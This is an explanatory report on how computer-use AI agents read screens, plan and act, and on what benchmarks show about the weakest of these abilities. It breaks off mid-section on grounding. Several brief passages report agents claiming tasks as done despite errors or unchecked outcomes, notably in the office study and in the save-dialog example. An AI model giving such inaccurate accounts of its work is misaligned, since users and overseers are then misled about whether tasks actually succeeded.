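# Reasoning, visual perception and action control in AI agents that use computers: how each works, how each has progressed, and which is weakest

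## How an agent operates a computer, and the three abilities it needs

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software, step by step, on a real or virtual machine. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and it uses the same windows, menus and files the person would. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 such agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. Early agents mostly learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Later ones rely on large pretrained models and increasingly work from images of the screen instead of text such as a web page's HTML. Today's agents are usually built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands.

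A computer-using agent needs three abilities: understanding what is on the screen, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on Microsoft Windows, described computer agents as systems that "perceive, plan, and act". Nearly every task needs all three abilities, and a failure in any one can spoil the result, so finding the weakest requires examining the steps within individual runs as well as the overall success rate.

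### One small task

Suppose budget.xlsx is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, with the months in column A and their totals in column B. A report in the next window gives the June total as 4,318.50. The user writes, "Enter the June total from the report in the budget and save the file."

The model operates the computer only through a program called the harness, which feeds it observations, executes its actions and manages its memory. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a harness that sends the model an instruction and makes 17 commands available, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type`, `key` and `zoom`. The model replies with commands, and the harness runs them. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide notes that, in its version, the model's first reply often just asks for a screenshot.

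In the June task the first screenshot shows both windows. The model picks out the total in the report and the empty cell beside "June", and writes five commands at once:

| Command | What the harness does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `left_click` at (412, 356) | Clicks the cell beside "June" | OK |
| `type` 4318.50 | Sends the characters to whatever has the keyboard focus | OK |
| `key` Return | Presses Enter, which commits the value | OK |
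| `key` ctrl+s | Presses the shortcut for saving | OK |
| `screenshot` | Captures the screen | A new image |

A step is one round of observing, deciding and acting. Batched actions are several actions taken in one step, without a new observation between them. If one fails, the harness skips the rest and reports them as not executed, because the model planned them assuming the earlier ones would work.

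An "OK" means only that the harness delivered the click or keystroke. By default, when an Excel file is first saved in Calc, a dialog box asks whether to keep that format, and the file isn't saved until someone answers. The new screenshot shows this dialog, so the model clicks the button that keeps the format and checks the screen again. It then replies in text without a command, which ends the loop. If the model hadn't looked at the screenshot showing the dialog, it might have reported a false success, with the file unchanged. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking it.

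The harness can also cause failures. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the harness may have to shrink each screenshot and then convert the model's coordinates back. For a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, Anthropic's sample code gives a scale factor of about 0.88, and the model's (412, 356) becomes roughly (468, 405) on the real display. If the harness skips this conversion, it clicks about 48 pixels too high and 56 too far left. With rows 20 pixels high, the click lands two rows above June, even though the model chose the right spot.

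Other harnesses run the same loop with a different kind of command. In the setup OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes a short script using a library such as PyAutoGUI, which simulates mouse and keyboard input. The developer's program then runs the script and returns its output, including screenshots. With either kind of command, the harness usually limits the number of rounds so that an agent that never finishes does not keep running up costs.

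### The loop in notation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, the benchmark on which much later work builds, describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$: everything in its memory and on its disk. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, and issues an action $a_t$, which moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, $\pi$:

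$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\; o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

In words, the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal $g$ and on everything it has observed and done so far. In the June task, $g$ is the user's sentence, $o_1$ is the first screenshot and $a_1$ is the batch in the table. State $s_2$ is the computer with the dialog open, and $o_2$ is the screenshot of it. A trajectory is the record of observations, reasoning and actions over a whole task.

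The computer is only partially observable because a screenshot leaves out other sheets, rows scrolled out of view, windows behind the front one, and the file on the disk. A saved budget and an unsaved one look alike on screen except for a small mark, but the task is finished only if the budget is saved. The agent has to use what it did and saw earlier to infer whether the file was saved.

The formula also gives the policy the entire history, whereas real agents often get less. Xie and colleagues gave their test models only the three most recent observations and actions. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models take in text and images, and advises developers on how to clear old screenshots out of a long run. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives the policy a separate term for persistent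 memory alongside the history. With or without such a term, the system has to preserve the task state, meaning what the agent must know at a given moment: the requirements, the work done, the facts found and the work left. This is easy when the task is to find the June total, but hard when the task takes several hundred steps.

### Three abilities, and one between them

Planning and task decomposition means choosing and ordering the subtasks that lead to the goal, and revising them when something unexpected happens. Here the subtasks are to find the total, find the cell, enter the value and save. An agent that enters the number correctly but does not save has failed at planning, because the file has not changed even though every click was right and the screen looks right. This ability also includes keeping track of the task state and verification, which is checking that an action or a finished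 task had the required result.

Screen understanding means turning the observation into correct facts about what the text and numbers say, which window is active, and whether a dialog is waiting for input. If the report prints a subtotal of 3,918.50 just above the total, an agent may copy the subtotal by mistake, enter it in the right cell and save the file. In that case the agent misread the screen, though its plan and execution were sound.

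Interaction with software means issuing commands that have the intended effect. If the spreadsheet takes half a second to respond to the click and the agent starts typing too soon, the first digits are lost and the cell ends up holding 18.50. Such timing problems are common enough that harnesses build in pauses. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click, and *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of much longer tasks, inserted a three-second pause after every action.

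An agent may read the total correctly and intend to click the cell beside "June", but give coordinates 20 pixels too high and overwrite the total for May. This is a failure of grounding, the skill of turning a description of an interface element, such as "the Save button", into its position on the screen. Grounding lies between perception and action, and researchers classify it differently. Chen and colleagues divide the loop into five functions (perceive, anticipate, plan, act, verify). They discuss SeeClick, a model that locates interface elements, under "perceive", but define "act" as the function that grounds a plan in an executable command. Yuan and colleagues, who labelled agents' behaviour, put misread screens and wrong coordinates into a single category. The same misplaced click can therefore count as a failure of perception in one study and of action in another, so a figure for "perception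 errors" is hard to interpret without knowing where the study put grounding.

The cause of a wrong result also can't be determined from the result alone. If the June cell holds 4,813.50, the agent may have misread the report or mistyped what it read, and the only way to tell is to check the trajectory.

### One model or several

An agent may divide these abilities among separate parts. The *OSWorld* project page distinguishes three kinds of system: general models, for which computer use is one skill among many; specialised models, which developers train for computer use alone; and agentic frameworks, which arrange one or more models in a fixed workflow. Commonly, one model in a framework plans the action and another locates its target on the screen. Such a system is a composed agent. In the June task, its planner would receive the screenshot and output "click the empty cell to the right of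 June". Its locator would take that sentence and the same screenshot and return the coordinates (412, 356).

The parts of a composed agent can be copies of one model. In the typical design that the *Computer Use Survey* describes, these copies have different prompts and pass control among themselves to plan, interpret the input and choose the action, calling outside tools where they help. *Agent S* (2024), an early composed agent, worked from a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the interface elements that an application exposes for screen readers. It supplemented the tree with a text-recognition program. Agents of this type can write `click(id)`, which names a numbered element, instead of `click(x, y)`. Ordinary code then looks up the element's position. This handles most of the grounding outside the model, but only when the application lists its elements properly,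 which some applications don't.

A single model trained end to end receives the screenshot and outputs the coordinates itself. Developers train such a model on recorded demonstrations or large collections of labelled interface elements, or they let it attempt tasks and reward success. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested seven models on *OSWorld 2.0*, all of which worked from screenshots and issued their own commands.

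The choice affects how easy it is to diagnose a failure. In a composed agent, the sentence that the planner passes to the locator is a record. If it names the right cell but the click lands on May, the locator is at fault. A single model may leave only a pair of coordinates, and the Claude models that support Anthropic's current toolset omit the text of their reasoning by default. However, the composed agent loses information in the hand-over, because even when the planner has identified the exact cell among forty similar ones, it must still describe that cell in words that distinguish it from the others.

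### The test beds

Most of the evidence on how well agents do all this comes from one family of benchmarks. *OSWorld*, released in April 2024, contains 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. Of these, 268 use one application and 101 use several. Each task starts on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the harness can reset), often with a file already open. The tasks are short. Students new to the software took a median of 112 seconds, and recent agents take about 30 steps. Thirty tasks are impossible, for instance because they ask for a feature that does not exist, and the agent earns credit on these by declaring failure.

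When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine. For the June task, it would open the saved file and compare the cell with 4318.50. It doesn't check how the number got there, so agents that find an unusual route aren't penalized. But the script checks only what its author thought to include. If it reads only the June cell, an agent that also erased May's data would still pass.

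Writing such scripts proved harder than the designers expected. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes how about ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct answers. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the team had to revise the script to accept either treatment of the blank line between them. The team mostly changed the scripts rather than the tasks, but scores from before and after July 2025 are not strictly comparable. Nor are scores from runs on all 369 tasks and runs on 361, since the maintainers allow testers to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

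*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, is a separate benchmark of 108 tasks. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, roughly 48 times as long as in the original, and one leading model needed an average of 318 steps. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim for a conference trip. It has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an inbox, check them against a bank account, and look up the employee number in an earlier claim, because the instruction does not give it. To keep conditions stable, the designers host 31 websites themselves, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank.

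Two features were not in the first *OSWorld*. In some tasks, a message changes the requirements while the agent is working. For example, just after the agent types the June total, a colleague might write that the report was wrong and the figure should be 4,381.50. The agent can also ask a simulated user questions when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The simulated user is a second model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

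### Finished tasks and partial credit

Each *OSWorld 2.0* task has about 27 checks on average. Most are scripts, but another model gives yes-or-no judgments on matters such as whether an edited picture looks as requested, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. The checks are used to calculate two measures. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. Partial score is the average share of checks passed per task, weighted where some checks count for more.

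Binary completion and partial score can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, two agents might each attempt four tasks with ten equally weighted checks per task. Agent A passes 10, 9, 9 and 6 checks. It completes one of the four tasks, so its binary completion is 25%, but its partial score is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 4, or 85%. Agent B passes 10, 10, 0 and 0, so it scores 50% on both measures, which puts it ahead of A on binary completion and behind on partial score.

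Longer tasks widen the gap between partial and binary scores. If an agent passed each of 27 checks with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, it would pass all of them only 44% of the time, since $0.97^{27} \approx 0.44$. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the expense-claim run that Yuan and colleagues trace in detail, the agent submitted the form after 492 steps with small errors in the daily allowance and a few attachments missing. Its partial score was 0.76, but its binary score was zero. The partial score is a better measure of how close the agent came, though the binary score would probably matter more to someone waiting for the reimbursement.

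## Reading the screen

An agent can enter the June total in the budget only if the harness sends it an observation that contains that total. Harnesses have used four kinds of observation, and each leaves out some information.

| Observation | What the model receives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Page source | The HTML code of a web page | The page's appearance, anything a script paints as pixels, and every program outside the browser |
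| Accessibility tree | A text list of interface elements, with roles, names and usually positions | Colours, pictures, drawn lines, and elements that the application does not expose |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | An image with a numbered box around each detected element | Numbers for elements that the marking program missed, and whatever the boxes cover |
| Plain screenshot | An image of the screen | Exact text, and everything not visible at that moment |

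Page source gives the exact text, but it may not match what is on the screen. The hardest case is a canvas, a rectangle in a web page that a script paints pixel by pixel. If the June budget were open in a spreadsheet drawn on a canvas, the page source could describe the whole grid as one rectangle of a certain size, without the word "June" or any of the totals. Microsoft's Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, according to *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

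An accessibility tree covers desktop programs as well as web pages, but its quality depends on the application's developers, who may leave a toolbar button unnamed or expose a whole chart as one unlabelled object. The numbered boxes drawn on some screenshots come from the accessibility tree or a separate detection program, so any element that source misses gets no number. On a dense spreadsheet, the boxes can also hide figures the agent has to read.

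Plain screenshots have largely become the standard input because they work with any program that draws on a screen, without the application's cooperation. Nakamura, who favours structured interfaces in the blog post *Computer-Use Agents Can't Tell What Just Happened on Screen*, concedes that this generality is the best argument for screenshots. They are less exact than an accessibility tree, which passes a value such as 4318.50 to the model as text. With a screenshot, the model has to recognise each character, and that depends partly on how many pixels the character has.

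### From screenshot to tokens

A vision-language model divides an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. Anthropic's guide to image input for the Claude models, *Vision*, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 for its recent models. In the usual design, a learned transformation converts the red, green and blue values in a patch (28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers for a 28-pixel patch) into a vector, a list of numbers like the one that represents a piece of text. Later layers process the image and text tokens together.

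For a Claude model, an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high costs

$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot therefore takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Anthropic limits both the longer side of an image and its number of tokens: 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, 1,568 of each for the others. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit almost always decides the final size. The 1920 by 1080 screenshot fits the newer models unchanged, but for the older ones it has to shrink to 1456 by 819. With ordinary images Anthropic's servers do the shrinking automatically, but they reject an oversized screenshot from a computer-use harness.

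To see the effect on small text, suppose the June budget is open in a 10-point font on a 4K screen, which has 3840 by 2160 pixels. A point is 1/72 of an inch, and at 100% display scaling software uses 96 pixels per inch, so the font size is 10 × 96 / 72 = 13.3 pixels. A digit is about 70% of that height, or 9.3 pixels. Many people set a 4K screen to 200% scaling, which doubles the digit's height.

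| Model | Image the model receives | Scale | Digit height at 100% | Digit height at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3840 × 2160 | 1.00 | 9.3 px | 18.7 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 0.67 | 6.3 px | 12.5 px |
| Earlier Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 0.38 | 3.5 px | 7.1 px |
| GPT-4o | 1365 × 768 | 0.36 | 3.3 px | 6.6 px |

A clean figure 8 needs at least five rows of pixels, three for the horizontal strokes and two for the gaps between them. At 3.5 pixels tall, the gaps close up and the digit blurs into grey, so 4,318.50 and 4,313.50 look nearly the same. The shades of grey keep some information, and a model may still guess correctly, especially if the column has to add up to a known sum, but reasoning cannot restore the detail that downscaling removed. Each patch also has to represent more of the screen. At a scale of 0.38, one 28-pixel patch covers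 a 74-pixel square of the original screen, or about four rows of the spreadsheet.

Part of the progress in reading since 2024 comes from larger images. OpenAI reduced the shorter side of a GPT-4o image to 768 pixels, while GPT-6 Astra can take the full 4K screenshot as 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches. OpenAI recommends this full-resolution setting, called "original", for computer use and for reading small text.

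Large screenshots become expensive over a long task. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, a 4K screenshot costs about 1.9 cents to process, and 300 screenshots at the maximum size come to 1.4 million tokens. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, in which the agent keeps the full list of its past actions but only the last few screenshots.

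### Cropping and zooming

A harness can avoid the loss by sending part of the screen at full resolution. A region of 1280 by 720 pixels, one ninth of a 4K screen, takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. This is small enough even for the older Claude models to process without shrinking, so the digits keep their original height of 9.3 pixels. Anthropic's `zoom` command is similar and lets the model choose the region. The agent can also raise the zoom level in the spreadsheet program, which redraws each digit with more pixels. Enlarging a screenshot after capture may make text easier for the model to process, but it adds no detail.

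Anthropic warns developers not to crop out important context just to enlarge the text. In the report from the June task, a subtotal of 3,918.50 stood just above the total. A crop that showed both numbers without their labels would be legible, but it wouldn't show which number was the total. The model also has to decide to zoom in, and it has no reason to do so when a blurred 8 looks like a clear 3.

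Once the text is legible, the model still has to interpret it. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends original resolution for tiny or handwritten text, and tools for zooming and cropping. It suggests more reasoning effort for charts, tables and diagrams only "once the image is already readable".

Examining an image more doesn't reliably help a model interpret it correctly, at least for scientific images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about such images three times each, with tools for running code and examining the picture. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% to 59%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. These images are harder to interpret than a spreadsheet, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an agent misreads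 a cell.

### What misreading costs in office work

The most direct evidence on reading errors in computer use comes from the office study that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026. It has 52 main tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In each task, the model gets a short brief and one or more files to edit. In the study's example, the model must fill in the June total on a sheet of office supplies and save the file.

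The model receives only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes. It gets no document text, accessibility tree or direct access to the files, which are in a real OneDrive folder. It has 17 tools: 15 for operating the browser, one that runs several actions in a batch, and one that ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the model has to deliver a second file, and the time limit is two hours. A deterministic grader, a program with fixed rules and no AI model, checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In the example, it checks that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged.

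GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the benchmark harder, such as by changing tasks until a model failed, but found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Five models (Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. The leading models lost few points, mostly on two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which both require the model to follow a drawn line. These tasks account for all of the points Opus lost, more than 90% of Astra's losses and more than 80% of Terra's and Sol's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. Opus lost about one task's worth of points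 in total, so it must have earned only about half the marks on the two line tasks.

Following a line is a different skill from reading a number. A printed total sits within a few neighbouring patches, but a line can run through dozens, and the model has to pick the right continuation at every crossing. One wrong choice leads to the wrong endpoint, even if every label is legible. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles (such as solid, dashed and dotted) vary, and with tasks that need precise localisation, such as locating chess pieces.

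Running the task again often does not help. For four of the models (Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Haiku and MiMo-V2.6-Pro), between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. With errors this consistent, a majority vote over several attempts would often confirm the wrong value, although it would remove most random misreadings. Checking a different view of the same cell is probably better than rereading the same image. The agents also rarely reported these losses and usually described the work as done.

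The result applies to short, well-specified tasks, where reading causes more of the best models' errors than operating the software does, though neither causes many. The 98% does not include 25 banking tasks that Artificial Analysis also built, which have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns.

### Noticing what changed

After each action, the agent also has to compare the new screenshot with the old one to work out what the action did. Suppose it presses Ctrl+S in the June budget. If the save succeeds, perhaps only a small mark in the title bar disappears, and an unrelated notification may change a much larger part of the screen at the same moment. The program may also be slow, so that the screenshot shows the state before the save took effect.

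*Desktop-Delta Bench*, by Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) of the chip company NVIDIA, isolated this ability. The paper defines the state of a desktop as the visible screen, which is all a screenshot shows, plus the files on disk, the running programs, hidden details such as the contents of the clipboard, and any corrections the user has made to the task.

To build the test, people did office work on an Ubuntu machine while a program recorded the screen ten times a second, along with every mouse and keyboard event. The recordings cover about 15 applications and 50 task domains. A second person reviewed each of the 3,209 candidate items and discarded the ambiguous ones, leaving 2,013. During the test, a model only receives images and answers questions about them, without operating a computer.

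In 463 of the items, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. The screenshots were taken seconds or minutes apart, so the model has to reason from the progress of the work, for example from an empty document to an edited one to a saved one. In 105 of these items, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. It represents the stale window or wrong file that an agent may mistake for its own work. The model isn't told whether there is a decoy, so there are twelve possible answers, and a random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

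The tests ran in July 2026 on eight models, four closed and four open. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, answering 65.1% of the items without a decoy correctly and 65.7% of those with one. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the decoy screenshot in 102 of 105 items (97.1%), but then put the remaining two screenshots in the right order only 54 times, barely better than chance. Its answers were therefore fully correct on 51.4% of the 105 items.

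Telling the models what the task was made them find decoys more often, by 6.9 percentage points on average, but lowered their accuracy on items without decoys by 2.2 points. More reasoning made little difference. Two of the open models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, repeated the input order of the images in 38% to 46% of their wrong answers and reversed it in at most 5.5%.

The other 1,550 items show the screen just before and just after a single action, and the model has to identify the action. Pillai and colleagues score this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an action or reports one that did not happen. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.96 on clicks and 0.93 on text entry, but only 0.75 on drags, 0.70 on scrolling and 0.66 on key commands. It named the exact keys for only 46.4% of the key commands, and no other model did better. This fits the Ctrl+S example, since keyboard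 shortcuts often change very little on the screen.

How much this hurts a working agent is less clear. Nakamura treats 65% as the chance of reading any one step correctly and concludes that an agent has a 1.3% chance of getting through ten steps without a misreading. That calculation is wrong because the 65% comes from ordering screenshots, while a working agent receives its screenshots in order and has a record of what it did between them. By the same arithmetic, an agent would get through 30 steps without a misreading about twice in a million attempts. Yet Pillai and colleagues note that leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, and those tasks take about 30 steps. Nakamura attributes such successes to luck, which is hard to believe at that rate. The ordering benchmark is better evidence that models have trouble interpreting changes when they lack a record of their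 actions, or when the record doesn't match what happened.

There is some evidence that agents do better when another model describes changes on the screen for them. Lee and colleagues trained a critic, a second model that runs alongside the agent. After each action, the critic compares the screenshots taken before and after it, describes the difference, and adds that description to a running summary of what the agent has achieved. It can also record that nothing happened, which matters when a click silently fails. Before the next action, the critic checks the proposed click position against the current screenshot.

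With this help, Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate over three benchmarks of web, mobile and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 31.0% to 38.3%. The largest gain was on web tasks, where Gemini's rate rose from 30.5% to 45.5%. These figures combine the effects of the summaries and the click checks, but Lee and colleagues also removed each part separately and found that both contributed.

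### Shapes, distances and drawings

*OSWorld 2.0* labels 45 of its 108 long tasks as needing visual-spatial precision, meaning that success depends on exact shapes, positions or layout. The table compares scores on these tasks with partial scores on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Visual-spatial tasks, partial score | Visual-spatial tasks, binary completion | All tasks, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
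| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 11.1% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 13.3% | about 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.5% | 8.9% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.8% | 4.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 19.8% | 2.2% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus by seven points on partial score, and *OSWorld 2.0* describes it as the stronger of the two on visual work. But Opus finished six of the 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished five, so GPT-5.5 has no lead in finished tasks. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, while the other four models did somewhat worse. This suggests that visual-spatial tasks are hard, but not much harder than the rest of the benchmark. The scores also include failures that had nothing to do with vision.

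*OSWorld 2.0* traces one run in which an agent had to rebuild a support bracket in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, from a PDF engineering drawing and a reference picture. The drawing shows the part from several sides, with dimensions and technical notes. The agent read the pattern of holes from these views, including four mounting holes of diameter 18 and two small ones of diameter 6. It then wrote a Python script to construct the part, compared the result with the reference picture, and rewrote the script twice.

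After 202 steps the agent had a bracket that looked right and earned a partial score of 0.35. The holes and overall dimensions were mostly correct, but the diameter of the main cylinder and the U-shaped slots were not. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes failures on this task to agents reading the dimensions but not consistently matching each one to the right feature and checking it. Comparing the model with a picture by eye was also a weak test, because a cylinder a few millimetres too wide looks much like a correct one. Measuring the finished part against the drawing would have been more reliable. The run therefore failed partly in perception and partly in verification, and the score does not separate the two.

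An interactive puzzle in the same benchmark is a clearer example. GPT-5.5 reached the puzzle and repeatedly tried to drag the pieces into place, but it did not complete the level because it could not reliably find or move them.

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind designed, tests newer models on similar material. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent has to turn architectural drawings, engineering schematics, clinical scans or other dense visual files into reports, spreadsheets, slides or marked-up images. Another AI agent grades the work against about 70 weighted criteria per task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 57% of the harder criteria by weight, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. These agents used code and image-viewing tools instead of a mouse and keyboard, so clicking errors cannot explain the missing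 points. The agents may have misread the drawings, but they may also have lacked professional knowledge or made poor slide decks.

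## Finding the right place on the screen

An agent that has read the June total correctly still has to click the right cell. Grounding supplies the position: a screenshot and a phrase go in, and a point on the screen comes out. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, treated this as a prediction problem. The model estimates

$$p(x, y \mid s, d),$$

the probability of each position $(x, y)$ given a screenshot $s$ and a description $d$, such as "the Save button". Testers draw a box around the target in advance. If the box runs from $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_2, y_2)$, the answer is correct when $x_1 \le x \le x_2$ and $y_1 \le y \le y_2$. A point near the edge of the button counts as much as one in the middle, just as it would for a person with a mouse.

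Suppose the June budget is open on a 4K screen at 100% scaling, and the Save icon in the toolbar is 24 pixels square, from (88, 78) to (112, 102). A click aimed at its centre, (100, 90), can be off by at most 12 pixels horizontally or vertically and still hit the icon. That margin is about 0.3% of the screen's width and 0.6% of its height. A click 20 pixels too far to the right lands on the next icon. If the harness first shrinks the screenshot to 1456 by 819, as the older Claude models require, the icon is only 9 pixels wide in the image the model receives, and the margin is less than 5 pixels.

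### The early work, in 2024

Grounding became a research topic of its own in January 2024, with models that are now long out of date. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) described SeeAct, a web agent built around GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could take images. GPT-4V looked at a web page and described the next action in words, and a second stage then had to find the element it meant. The researchers tried three automatic methods: searching the HTML for an element with the described text and type, having GPT-4V choose from a written list of candidates, and having it choose from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. For comparison, people read the model's descriptions and picked the elements.

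The best automatic method, the written list, completed 37.8% of 90 tasks on live websites, while the version with human grounding completed 51.1%. The gap was wider for single steps on stored pages, where the written list succeeded on 33% to 42% of steps and human grounding on 62% to 65%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that grounding was a major bottleneck.

In whole tasks, the two success rates are 34 and 46 out of 90. Near-perfect grounding would therefore have prevented about 12 of the 56 failures. The other 44 had causes that better pointing could not fix.

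SeeAct depended on HTML, which desktop programs do not have. Three projects that year trained models to find elements from the screenshot alone. Web pages made this affordable, because a page's code gives the text and position of each element, so a program can produce millions of labelled examples without human annotators. One of the projects, by Cheng and colleagues, also created ScreenSpot, a test of 1,272 instructions on phone, desktop and web screenshots. The other two were UGround, from *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and OS-Atlas, from *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

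| Model | Labelled elements in training | Screenshots in training | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | No special training | No special training | 16.2% |
| SeeClick | 3.3 million | 0.36 million | 53.4% |
| UGround | 10 million | 1.3 million | 73.3% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 13 million | 2.3 million | 82.5% |

The data also became more varied. Gou and colleagues varied the phrases, because people may refer to an element by its looks ("the floppy-disk icon"), its position ("the icon to the right of Open") or its function ("save the file"). Wu and colleagues added desktop screenshots, using a program that clicked through applications and read the elements' positions from the accessibility tree.

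The two teams disagreed about whether desktop data was necessary. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only on web pages struggled on other platforms. UGround's training set had web and Android screenshots but no desktop ones. Yet a later version of UGround found 76.4% of ScreenSpot's desktop icons and widgets, while OS-Atlas-7B, built on the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, found 62.9%. The variety of the phrases in UGround's training set may have made up for the missing desktop screenshots.

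### Writing coordinates, or pointing without them

Most grounding models output coordinates as text, one token after another. SeeClick's training answers looked like "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. UGround used pixel coordinates. *GroundGUI* (2026), a more recent model and dataset, uses whole numbers from 0 to 1000.

The unit used for coordinates limits precision. If a model gives horizontal position as a fraction of the screen's width, to two decimal places, neighbouring positions on a 4K screen are 38.4 pixels apart. The Save icon spans pixels 88 to 112, between 0.02 (pixel 77) and 0.03 (pixel 115), so no two-decimal answer can hit it. On a whole-number scale of 0 to 1000, positions are 3.84 pixels apart, and seven of them fall inside the icon.

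Ordinary training on text also doesn't directly account for how far a predicted coordinate is from the correct one. It makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely, whether the alternatives are near or far. If the correct coordinate is 100, then 99 is only one pixel off but shares no digits with it, while 900 shares two of its three digits and is 800 pixels off. A model can still learn the geometry from enough examples.

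*GUI-Actor* (2025) avoids coordinates altogether. The model produces a special pointing token, and an added module compares that token with every patch of the screenshot. In simplified form, if the pointing token has the vector $q$ and patch $i$ has the vector $k_i$, the patch receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and training shifts them towards the patches that overlap the target. High-weight patches form candidate regions, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one the agent clicks. A single pass produces several candidates, whereas a model that writes coordinates has to generate a new answer for each.

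*GUI-AIMA* (2025) drops the added module and instead uses the attention weights that a vision-language model already computes to relate words to parts of an image. In a comparison on 45,000 training examples, even a version that simply averaged these weights learned faster than GUI-Actor's method on the harder, high-resolution targets.

A model that points at patches can select the right patch and still miss the target if the screenshot has been shrunk. With 28-pixel patches and a full-size screenshot, the patch that covers most of the Save icon has its centre at (98, 98), inside the icon. At a scale of 0.38, the patch containing the icon covers 74 by 74 pixels of the real screen, and its centre is at about (111, 111), 9 pixels below the icon's lower edge.

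### Looking twice

Zooming in helps with either approach. In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this with OS-Atlas-7B on a new benchmark of small targets. In the simplest, ReGround, the model first guesses a point on the full screenshot. A program then crops a 1024-by-1024-pixel square around the guess, and the model looks for the target again in that crop.

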